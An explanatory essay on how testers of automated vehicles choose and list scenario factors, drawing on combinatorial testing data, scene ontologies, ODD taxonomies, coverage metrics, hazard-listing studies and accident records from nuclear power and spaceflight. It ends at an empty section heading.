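Covering arrays are only useful if real failures involve few factors, which NIST researchers began to examine in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts the conditions that must hold together to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two. The wet-street failure has a count of three because it requires a fast car, a short distance and poor grip.

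The researchers compiled failure records from several sources. Over fifteen years, 342 US medical device recalls involved software, and 109 of the reports gave enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these 109 faults, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In bug reports on the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The researchers also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data themselves. Single conditions triggered 67% of those failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%.

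Later NIST material reports the same pattern on more evidence. According to *Our Research Program*, none of the failures in thousands of reports involved more than six interacting variables. Under what NIST calls the interaction rule, most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive" but adds that they do not guarantee finding every defect. An earlier NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the data "certainly not conclusive" and disclosed that in one of its six studies the researchers had planted the errors.

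Pairwise testing alone can miss many bugs. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in which testing pairs of input values exposed over 80% of the errors in the plans but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

It is uncertain how far the rule carries over to driving. The 2004 paper covered databases, browsers, servers and small embedded devices, and it warns that the method may suit real-time software less well if failures there depend on sequences of events, which are common in driving. The method also needs a few distinct values per factor, so testers have to sort a continuous quantity such as grip into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. If they put grips of 0.4 and 0.5 into one class called "wet", the assumption fails for a pedestrian at 30 metres, because a car at 50 km/h stops in time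 at 0.5 but hits the pedestrian at 0.4. For a pedestrian at 25 metres the two values behave alike, so the right classes depend on the other parameters.

A more basic limitation applies to omitted factors. A covering array covers only the factors and values that a tester lists. If grip is not on the list, neither a pairwise nor a six-way array can include the wet-street failure. The studies also start from a list, though less obviously. Researchers could count the conditions behind a failure only after somebody had worked out what triggered it, and for 233 of the 342 medical recalls the reports did not permit a count. The rule is therefore evidence about how many of the recognised factors a failure needs, not about how many factors a complete list would contain.

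If the rule does hold for driving, a missing entry on the list matters more. A few dozen well-chosen runs might then expose most failures among the listed factors, and the remaining failures would come largely from factors and values that nobody listed. Such a failure can have a single trigger. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, causing a numerical conversion in its software to fail. One test at the new rocket's velocity could have exposed the fault.

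## Do standard lists of driving conditions cover everything that matters?

Engineers rarely start a list of factors from nothing. Researchers and standards bodies have published general schemes that sort the properties of a road scene into a few groups, and a team can go through each group and ask what in it might affect its vehicle. If the testers in the pedestrian example had used such a scheme, they would have reached the weather group and probably thought of rain. They might also have thought of worn tyres or a dirty lens, depending on how the scheme defines its groups and how detailed its entries are.

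### Layers of a road scene

Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, wanted a computer to generate the catalogue of scenes for testing a vehicle on motorways. In their view, experts are good at identifying difficult or unlikely scenes, but they work creatively rather than systematically and cannot guarantee that they have found every combination. Experts would therefore write down only the elements of a road scene and the rules for combining them, and a program would generate the combinations. Computer scientists call such a formal store of concepts and rules an ontology. Theirs had five layers, adapted from an earlier four-layer model.

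PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, adopted the layers for motorways, and later related work added a sixth layer for digital information. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) then adapted the six layers to city streets. The last column of the table classifies the pedestrian example using this urban version.

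| Layer | Five layers (Bagschik and colleagues) | Six layers (Scholtes and colleagues) | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout | Road network, markings, signs and traffic lights | Slope |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure, such as signs and barriers | Roadside structures, such as buildings, trees and lamps | Street lamps |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | – |
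| 4 | Road users, other objects and manoeuvres | Dynamic objects, including parked vehicles | Car speed, pedestrian speed, step-out distance; parked van, bicycle, second pedestrian, dark clothing |
| 5 | Weather and other environmental effects | Weather, light and the state of the road surface | Standing water, low sun, whether the lamps are lit |
| 6 | – | Digital information, such as messages between vehicles | – |

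All three parameters that the testers varied are in layer 4. The table's empty rows show that they varied nothing about the road, the roadside or the weather, and can prompt them to ask what might go there. In layer 3, for example, roadworks might force the pedestrian off the pavement, or there might be sand on the road.

The program of Bagschik and colleagues generates driving scenes by combining the elements listed in an ontology. Their ontology for German motorways had 284 classes of things and 75 inference rules. For a three-lane motorway with three vehicles in good weather, the program generated all 1,016 scenes that the rules allowed. It also generated 652 versions of the road and its traffic rules without any traffic. An analyst can look for mistakes by checking the few hundred entries in the ontology instead of reading every generated scene. Generating the scenes automatically removes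 most of the risk of forgetting a combination, but the program cannot include an element that nobody entered.

Researchers disagree about which layer some things belong in. Scholtes and colleagues put road markings in layer 1, and report that the markings were there originally but moved to layer 2 in a later version of the five-layer model. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands beside the road, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies on the road. Bagschik and colleagues call a change temporary if it lasts no more than a day. Scholtes and colleagues found thresholds of one day, 180 days and three months in German rules on roadworks, markings and temporary buildings, and recommended deciding case by case. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) classes congestion as a temporary change, whereas Scholtes and colleagues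 put traffic jams in layer 4. These differences hardly matter to a team that sticks to one version, but they make it hard to compare two teams' results layer by layer.

### Factors without a layer

The table contains eight of the twelve factors that the testers left out. The other four are road friction, dirt on the camera lens, worn tyres and a heavy load in the boot.

Bagschik and colleagues treated friction as a property of the lane in layer 1, which rain in layer 5 could change. Scholtes and colleagues deliberately removed it. Friction depends on the tyre as well as the road, and they wanted a description of the surroundings that is the same for every vehicle. An engineer can calculate friction from the surface, the weather and the tyre. They left out occlusion for the same reason. The parked van is in layer 4, but an engineer has to work out from the car's position that the van hides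 the pedestrian.

Leaving the car under test out of the layers keeps the model tidy, but a team that relies on the layers alone will miss tyre wear and the load in the boot. A careful team can add a separate list for the vehicle. Scholtes and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may need additions for machine perception, such as reflections and contamination. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that properties in every layer can affect how well a vehicle perceives the moving objects in layer 4.

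### Having a place for a factor and naming it

Even if a factor belongs to a layer, someone still has to list it. Snow, freezing fog and a low sun reflected off a wet road all belong in Layer 5, but the word "weather" doesn't specify any of them. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), the six layers provide the top-level structure, and an ontology has to supply the individual entities, their properties and the relations between them.

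A list of driving conditions can easily be complete at its top level. For example, everything on a street either moves or does not, so a list with those two categories covers everything there, but it would not prompt anyone to consider snow. Lists become useful as their entries become more specific, but they include only the specific conditions that someone thought of.

Bagschik and colleagues encountered this in their own program. Motorcycles and trucks both belong in layer 4, but the program gave vehicles no dimensions and assigned each to one position in its lane, so it could not generate two motorcycles riding one behind the other alongside a single truck. They had not yet implemented layer 3, so none of their scenes contained roadworks, and the program took the weather from a short list of predefined settings. They noted that some real roads deviate slightly from the design guidelines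 they had based their rules on, and that only real-world data can identify these roads, so they recommended using the program alongside such data.

Scholtes and colleagues are more specific, naming gravel, potholes and manhole covers in layer 1 and temporary markings in layer 3. But they call their table of examples incomplete, and some things would be hard to place. They put a traffic light in layer 1 and its state in layer 6, because a controller switches that state. If the red bulb burns out, the driver sees no light when the controller's state is "red". An engineer who thought of this failure could record the broken bulb as a temporary change in layer 3.

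### Taxonomies of the operational design domain

A second family of schemes describes the operational design domain. Manufacturers use these taxonomies to state where and when their systems may drive, in terms they share with testers and regulators. The British standards body BSI published one as PAS 1883 in 2020, and ISO followed in 2023 with ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Specification for operational design domain*, which mainly concerns levels 3 and 4. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US road safety agency NHTSA, presents a taxonomy developed after a review of press releases, videos, journals and conference papers. ASAM's OpenODD project deals with how to write the definition in a form computers can read.

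| Scheme | Top-level branches |
|---|---|
| BSI PAS 1883 | Scenery; environmental conditions; dynamic elements |
| ISO 34503 | Scenery; environmental conditions; dynamic elements |
| NHTSA framework | Physical infrastructure; operational constraints; objects; connectivity; environmental conditions; zones |
| ASAM OpenODD | A machine-readable format for ODD definitions, not a list of conditions |

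The NHTSA framework has twice as many top-level categories as the British and ISO schemes, but it does not necessarily cover more. The British scheme, PAS 1883, for example, includes connectivity under environmental conditions. The differences that matter to a tester are in the lower-level categories. Thorn and colleagues point out that rain varies greatly in droplet size and that the boundaries between light, moderate and heavy rain are hard to define. They meant the NHTSA taxonomy as a foundation for developers to refine.

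Developers can exclude a listed condition, such as snow, instead of testing it. They could also declare that anything unlisted lies outside the ODD, which would make the list formally complete. But the car would then have to detect unlisted conditions, and developers cannot test that ability on conditions they have not thought of. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions a vehicle actually encounters.

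### Starting from what the car has to do

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) derives test scenarios from the driving task instead of the surroundings. Its safety evaluation framework divides driving into perceiving, judging and controlling, and bases scenarios on what can disturb each stage. Something can stop the sensors from detecting an object, other road users can move in a way that calls for a difficult decision, and wind or a slippery surface can stop the car from following its planned path. Bolovinou (2022) reports the same division in a draft ISO standard, which proposes separate scenarios for testing perception, decision-making and control.

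JAMA's claim to be systematic rests on physics. The situations a car may meet are unlimited, but they can affect it only through a limited number of physical principles. A camera, for example, detects light, so anything that disturbs it must change the light that reaches the sensor or the way the sensor responds. An engineer can trace the light's path from a pedestrian to the lens and ask what could go wrong at each point.

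This approach includes the four factors that the six layers leave out. Dirt on the lens disturbs the perceiving stage, and poor friction, worn tyres and a heavy load disturb the controlling stage. The two approaches complement each other because testers can use a list of surroundings to think of things in the street and a list of stages to think of ways the car can fail.

The three stages form a complete division if every failure arises in at least one of them, but this is again completeness only at the top level. A tester who knows that something may disturb perception does not know from that alone to try a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The physical argument is also weaker for judging, which depends on what other people do and how the software interprets it. Learned perception software has a similar problem, because it can miss a person in a clear image for reasons that optics does not explain.

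The published standards are limited in scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario based safety evaluation framework* excludes misuse, the human–machine interface and cybersecurity. It applies to limited-access highways, so a team could follow it thoroughly without considering pedestrians on city streets.

### What the published methods varied

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed methods for generating test scenarios to see how much of the five layers they use. They collected 892 articles published before 2023 and kept 159 after removing duplicates and articles that did not fit their criteria. The largest group of methods derived scenarios from recorded traffic.

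Methods that search for failures by optimisation, such as falsification, put the most emphasis on moving objects and dealt with little else. Temporary changes such as roadworks received the least attention. Birkemeyer and colleagues suggest that methods focus on moving objects because other road users change their behaviour quickly and are hard to predict, while roads and signs change slowly and developers can store them in a detailed map.

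They then found that every method addressing all five layers had missing elements. Each automated method lacked at least one item they considered probably relevant on real roads. These items, which two or three people could name, included gravel, yellow lane markings, a defective bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. Human experts could add them, but Birkemeyer and colleagues regard expert-based methods as too laborious for large-scale use and limited by what people know. They also suspect that some gaps come from the simulators.

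Their count describes the field at the end of 2022. Since then, Yang and colleagues have varied weather and road surface, while Putze and colleagues have kept both fixed.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper way to find which types of conflict are missing from recorded drives. It trains a small model to identify conflicts from the internal data that the vehicle's perception software already produces, which avoids the expense of using human annotators or a large vision-language model for every scene. The paper defines coverage broadly, to include all possible environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD, but measures it against 95 types of conflict from a US study of human drivers, such as rear-end collisions and turns across another vehicle's path. The tool therefore cannot find types of conflict that are missing from that list. A failure peculiar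 to machines, such as braking for a picture of a person on a billboard, may have no type of its own in a list compiled from human driving.

### Coverage and completeness

A team can report excellent coverage of a list that lacks something important. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines coverage as the extent to which the collected scenarios reach the aspects of interest, and completeness as how little is missing from the data. It distinguishes two types of each, one measured against the ODD and the other against the recordings.

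| | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | Do the scenarios reach every relevant aspect of the ODD? | Do the recordings contain every relevant detail of the ODD? |
| Type II | Do the scenarios reach every relevant aspect of the recordings? | Do the scenarios describe every relevant detail in the recordings? |

Suppose the ODD calls for pedestrians crossing by day and by night, and a fleet has recorded both, so the scenarios have full type I coverage in this respect. If the sensors stored each pedestrian as a moving point, the recordings omit the bicycle that one pedestrian was pushing, which is a gap in type I completeness. If the recordings show the bicycle but the scenario format has no field for it, the gap is in type II completeness. Coverage stays at 100% in both cases.

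For type I coverage, de Gelder and colleagues attach tags to scenarios and count them:

coverage(n) = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C)).

Here |L| is the number of tags, |C| is the number of scenario categories, and N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a given tag. The sum runs over all pairs of tag and category. The team wants n examples of each pair, and taking the minimum prevents a surplus of one pair from offsetting a shortage of another.

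In the pedestrian example, with one category, "pedestrian crosses", two tags, "daylight" and "darkness", and n = 10, at most 10 recordings count for each tag. With 400 daylight recordings and 5 at night, coverage is (10 + 5) / 20 = 75%. Five more night recordings raise it to 100%. If somebody then adds the tag "wet road" and the database has no wet-road recordings, coverage falls to 20 / 30, or 67%, although neither the database nor the car has changed. A team that aims for a high percentage therefore has a reason not to think of new factors.

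De Gelder and colleagues tried their metrics on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They used ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and 18 tags for the type, position, speed and movement of the surrounding vehicles. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so coverage for n = 10 was 100%, although no tag concerned weather, light or the road surface. They present the experiment as an illustration and expect a real application to need many more tags and categories.

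They also measured type II coverage, the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario, and found it was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle did anything on their list. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. Here the metric did reveal a missing category, because the unexplained moments were in the data. But they warn that two vague categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100% coverage.

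Their criteria for a useful metric explain why coverage cannot reveal an omitted factor. They want a percentage that can reach 100%, so they need a finite list to divide by. Completeness has no such list, and they leave measuring it to future research. They also leave open whether the ODD, which both types take as given, matches the conditions the vehicle will meet.

### Two to the power of n

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) counts combinations of features instead of single tags. Each feature, such as oncoming traffic or a crossing pedestrian, is either present or absent in a drive, so n independent features produce 2ⁿ classes of scenario. Three features give eight classes, and a database with drives from only one class covers 12.5% of them. Many features depend on others, however. For example, a car cannot change lanes on a single-lane road.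 The paper therefore arranges the features in a tree that rules out impossible combinations, which reduces the number of classes.

The test of the method used 100 simulated runs of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles per run. Each vehicle was observed in turn, which gave 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments. The drives reached every class based only on features of the road and its signs, 72% of those based on features of other road users, and only 26% of those in the full tree, where 3,702 classes went unseen. In a smaller tree that combined the road with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three quarters of the segments. Because a few classes account for most of the driving, random driving takes a long time to reach the last classes, as in the coupon collector's problem in probability theory.

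The method can list the missing classes, which a team can then test on purpose. It also showed that some pairs of features, such as overtaking and a red light, never occurred together. But it can list only combinations of features in the tree. Schallau and colleagues took their features from the six-layer model and left out layers 3 and 6 because their simulated test environment had no temporary changes or digital information, so their 26% was calculated from a tree without roadworks.

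The same arithmetic shows how much a coverage figure can fall when features are added to the list. Suppose a team has tested all 2ⁿ classes and reports 100% coverage. If it left out m features with two settings each, and all its tests used the default settings of those features, it has covered 2ⁿ of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ classes, or one in 2ᵐ. With the twelve omitted factors of the pedestrian example, 100% becomes one in 4,096. The car may still be safe in the untested classes, but the team cannot correct its coverage figure because it does not know m.

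### Can a list be complete by construction?

One missing item is enough to show that a list is incomplete. Birkemeyer and colleagues relied on this because checking that a layer contains every possible element is infeasible, but they needed only expert knowledge to find a missing one. Adding items to a list can't show that it is complete. Someone would have to compare it with the world, and they would need another list to do that, which could also be incomplete.

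Supporters of completeness by construction can reasonably answer that they divide the whole into parts that leave nothing out, and then divide each part again, rather than trying to think of everything separately. JAMA's three stages are one example, and the range of decelerations that stood in for unnamed factors in the pedestrian example is another. The argument is stronger in a small domain. Birkemeyer and colleagues consider it possible to cover a delimited ODD, and a shuttle that runs at walking pace on a fenced site has far fewer conditions to list than a taxi in a city.

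Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), of the car supplier Bosch, argue the opposite in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, which covers neural networks that interpret sensor data. They conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description of the relevant part of the world, and that it is practically impossible to determine all the properties that matter. A tester can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs and road users when testing a planner, but testing camera software also requires the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object. As the description approaches pixel-level detail, the number of combinations becomes practically infinite. The researchers recommend recording data in many real situations, so that details nobody specified can enter the data by chance.

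Traffic also changes over time. Electric scooters are their example of a road user that developers had not foreseen. Many datasets for training detectors lack them, so the software would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. The speed range in the pedestrian example ends at 6 km/h, but a scooter can easily go three times as fast. A list that was complete for a city would have become incomplete when the first scooters arrived, even if its writers had made no mistake.

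The two sides are partly talking about different levels of detail. A division into perceiving, judging and controlling can remain complete when scooters appear on the roads, because any trouble they cause must arise at one of those stages, but an older list of road users will be missing them. Testers need the detailed entries to run concrete scenarios, and at that level the objection of Abrecht and colleagues seems to me decisive for vehicles on public roads. Completeness by construction is most convincing where engineers can bound an effect, as with braking, and least convincing where they have to list what a camera might see.

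Comparing several lists helps to find omissions, because an item on one may be missing from another. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence that they are complete, since they are not independent. The six-layer and five-layer models both descend from the same four layers, Scholtes and colleagues renamed their fifth layer partly to match publications on ODDs, and Schallau and colleagues built their tree from the six layers. If all the lists omit the same condition, only something outside them, such as an accident or a question from a tyre engineer, will reveal it.

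## How much do people miss when they list hazards in advance?

A tyre engineer reviewing a draft parameter list can point out that grip is missing. This safeguard works only if reviewers notice what a list leaves out, an ability psychologists began to test in the 1970s.

### A list with half its branches removed

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree for a car that fails to start to study how a tree's layout affects people's judgment of it. Their later overview, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the main results.

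One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. The researchers warned every group that the list of causes was probably incomplete. The students then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
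|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | cut |
| Starting system | 19.5 | cut | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | cut |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | cut | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | cut |
| Mischief | 5.1 | cut | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "Other" if students had allowed for the cuts | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The causes missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 delays in the full one, so "all other problems" should have grown by 39, but it grew by only 6. In the second pruned tree, it should have grown by 53 but grew by only 15. The students assigned the remaining delays to the causes still listed. A second experiment gave the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged it less likely that the car would fail to start.

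The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. "Other" should have risen from 6.0 to 44.1 but reached only 21.5. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people, but the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other" compared with the students' 16% on the same tree. These groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still did not adjust fully.

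Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, causes that are not on the page do not come to mind. Under ambiguity, the branches have vague borders, so someone might count a faulty starter under "battery". Under credibility, people assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes. That assumption is sensible in daily life but harmful in a safety review, where reviewers are supposed to check whether the list left something out.

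Nobody compared the participants' estimates with garage records, so the experiments show how people respond to a gap in a list, not how often cars fail for each reason. The participants also judged a list that someone else had written, whereas engineers who choose parameters have to write their own.

### Testers who had the specification in front of them

Software testers do a similar job when they work from a specification, the document that describes what a program should do. They identify categories, which are properties of the input or environment that affect how the program behaves, and divide each category into classes of values. A category corresponds to a factor in a driving scenario.

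In *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004) studied the mistakes testers make when they identify categories and choices without a systematic method. The testers were 92 students with little or no work experience. In *Contributions of tester experience and a checklist guideline to the identification*, Poon, Tse and colleagues (2010) gave the same three commercial specifications to 16 professionals with 8 to 20 years in software development and testing. The specifications covered a wholesaler's credit sales, credit card purchases, and airline meal planning, which was the most complex.

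The professionals did the exercise twice. After the first round, the researchers discussed the mistakes with them and gave them a checklist for finding missing or badly formed categories. Each professional then worked on a specification they had not seen before. The table shows the average number of categories missing from one person's list.

| Specification | Students | Professionals | Professionals with checklist |
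|---|---|---|---|
| Credit sales | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Card purchases | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Airline meals | 3.59 | 1.38 | 0.50 |

On the airline specification, the students listed 14 categories on average and missed 3.6, while the professionals listed about 17 and missed 1.4. Poon and colleagues conclude that experience helps a lot, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the airline specification. On card purchases the two groups did about equally well. On credit sales the professionals did worse, missing five categories across 8 lists, while the students missed one across 48. With only eight professionals per specification, one or two careless people could account for the professionals' worse result.

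Professionals who had just reviewed their own errors and had a checklist still left out 7 relevant categories in 24 lists, down from 21 in the same number of lists without the checklist. The researchers acknowledge that practice and the discussion of earlier mistakes may explain part of the improvement. One of them also marked all the answers, knowing what the team expected to find.

Listing the hazards in a driving scenario is harder than any of these exercises. The wholesaler's specification mentions the customer's credit status and credit limit, so a careful reader can find them, and a marker can check the tester's list against the text. No document lists everything on a street that affects whether a car stops. The testers' error rates are therefore better treated as a lower bound for this kind of work than as an estimate for automated vehicles.

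### HAZOP and STPA on the pedestrian example

Because people forget hazards, safety engineers have developed procedures that require an analyst to ask a fixed set of questions. Two common ones are HAZOP and STPA.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team writes down what each part of a system is meant to do, then combines that intention with each guideword from a short list, such as "no", "less" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent the harm. In the pedestrian example, the intention might be that the car brakes and stops before it reaches the pedestrian.

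| Guideword | Deviation | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car does not brake | Parked van, dirt on the lens, dark clothing |
| Less | The car brakes too weakly | Poor road friction, standing water, slope, worn tyres, heavy load |
| Late | The car brakes after more than half a second | Low sun, poor street lighting, a bicycle the pedestrian is pushing |
| Part of | The car stops for one person and then drives on | Second pedestrian behind the first |
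| More | The car brakes harder than it needs to | Software overestimates the danger |

The first four rows contain all twelve factors that the testers had left out. This is weaker evidence for the guidewords than it appears, because whoever filled in the last column already knew the twelve. The guideword "less" leads a team to weak braking, but somebody still has to think of tyres as a cause.

The result also depends on how the team words the intention. If the team had written that the car applies full braking within half a second, the car would do so on a wet street and still hit the pedestrian. Nothing would deviate from the intention, so the guidewords would not lead the team to consider water on the road.

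System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids this problem by starting from the harm.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. Here the loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is a car that is too close to a person to stop.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the information it gets back. The driving software commands the brakes and the speed, and it receives camera images and a speed signal.
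3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the software does not give the command when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.
4. They look for reasons why this could happen, including wrong beliefs in the software, missing information, and commands that the car cannot carry out.

In the third step, the analysts might write that the software does not slow the car when it could not stop within the distance it can see. In the fourth, they ask why, and find that the software assumes a grip of 0.8 and receives no signal that would correct this value. The same weakness made Yang and colleagues' simulated car slide out of its lane on snow. STPA can find such a weakness even when no component has failed, so it suits the hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

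But the fourth step depends on the analyst's knowledge, just as listing causes in HAZOP does. An analyst who draws the camera as a box that delivers "position of pedestrian" may ask why the position could be missing or late without thinking of a person pushing a bicycle. Somebody also chose what to include in the diagram. If it omits the driver of the car behind, the analysis will not consider how that driver reacts to sudden braking.

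Applying two hazard analysis methods to the same system and comparing their lists gives only a minimum for how many hazards each missed. If HAZOP finds 40 hazards and STPA finds 50, with 30 in common, then HAZOP missed at least 20 and STPA at least 10, but these numbers leave out any hazards that both missed. To learn about those, one needs a system that operated for years after its analysts had finished.

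### Predicted and observed accidents

Nuclear power and spaceflight have such records. Engineers in both fields use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the scenarios that lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. Any scenario they leave out adds nothing to the total. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared these predictions with what later happened. Dezfuli works at NASA, and the paper draws largely on a NASA safety handbook. They group unknown risks with underappreciated ones, which engineers had identified but whose probability or severity they had underestimated.

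The Reactor Safety Study, published in the United States in 1975, was the first detailed assessment of this kind. It predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, four times the predicted rate.

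If the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents by 2012 would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The record is therefore evidence against the prediction, but the factor of four is only a rough figure, because it rests on three accidents and two of them happened outside the United States, while the study concerned American reactors.

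The study's omissions are more informative. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the Three Mile Island accident became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and Benjamin and colleagues admit that some people would dispute even that. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 years, which is close to what the study predicted. On this reading, the engineers estimated the listed scenarios quite well, and the error came from scenarios missing from the list.

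Slovic and colleagues describe another gap of this kind. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. An analyst who checked the five systems one at a time could have found each reliable.

The Space Shuttle flew more than a hundred times and lost two crews. After the second loss, analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of each past flight. They put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. A 1982 estimate based on engineering judgment had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another analyst who relied more on data estimated about 1 in 35.

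Benjamin and colleagues then removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model to estimate the risk that a careful analysis would have found at the time. Just before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the risk in the hindsight model was about five times this estimate. The ratio therefore depends on the hindsight model being right.

Engineers knew before the *Challenger* accident that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the *Columbia* accident that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Teams that test automated vehicles could make the same mistake, since people can stop worrying about a known factor after a long run of clean results.

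To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, which also made the Shuttle more dangerous. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. Software updates to a car can have similar side effects.

### How far the record carries over to cars

New rockets fail often at first. In the first five launches of each of 15 systems that debuted between 1957 and 1995, 21 of 75 (28%) failed to reach orbit. Over all launches up to 1999, the rate was about 7%. Some of this improvement came from reducing risks that engineers already knew about, rather than from discovering unknown causes.

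Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas. Both countries had built these rockets in a hurry during the Cold War. The ratio was about one for Delta, which was developed from an older rocket, Thor. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, and Delta's designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Other researchers have derived quite different early failure rates from the same launch data, so the order of the three rockets is more reliable than the ratios.

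Benjamin and colleagues argue from this history that developers should leave a margin between the risk they calculate and the risk they are allowed. If a car developer calculates one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, a factor between three and ten would raise that to one per 10 to 33 million. No evidence shows that this range is right for vehicles, and the factor is of no use after a falsification campaign that finds no failure, because such a campaign gives no estimate of risk to multiply.

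The causes that Benjamin and colleagues list carry over better than their numbers do. These causes include new technology, parts that interact in unexpected ways, schedule pressure, and work divided among suppliers without enough oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation used metric units and another used imperial ones. A camera supplier and a test team that do not share what they know run a similar risk.

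Cars also have an advantage over rockets, because a fleet can drive more in a week than a rocket family flies in decades, so rare causes of failure should show up sooner. For the rockets and the Shuttle, total risk halved about every 40 flights while unknown causes dominated, because engineers removed each cause once it had appeared. Cars can improve in the same way only if their developers recognise what went wrong, which is harder when a car brakes late and nobody is hurt than when a rocket explodes. Experience from one place may also be less useful in another. A company that takes a proven system to a city with snow and trams can still use what it learned about the car, but it has to learn about the city from the beginning.

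## What have deployed vehicles met that their developers had not prepared for?

Driverless taxis now drive millions of miles a week on streets where all factors act together, including those no engineer has listed. When a taxi hits somebody or breaks a traffic law in public view, investigators and regulators record what happened. Readers of these records can often judge whether the developers had left the important factor off their list, had listed it but not tested the combination in which it occurred, or had known about the situation and handled it badly.

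Sorting these events takes some guesswork because companies rarely publish their lists of scenarios. Much of the American evidence also comes from the companies. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to write its own recall report and file it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, so the cars can stay in service.

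### Four cases from 2018 to 2023

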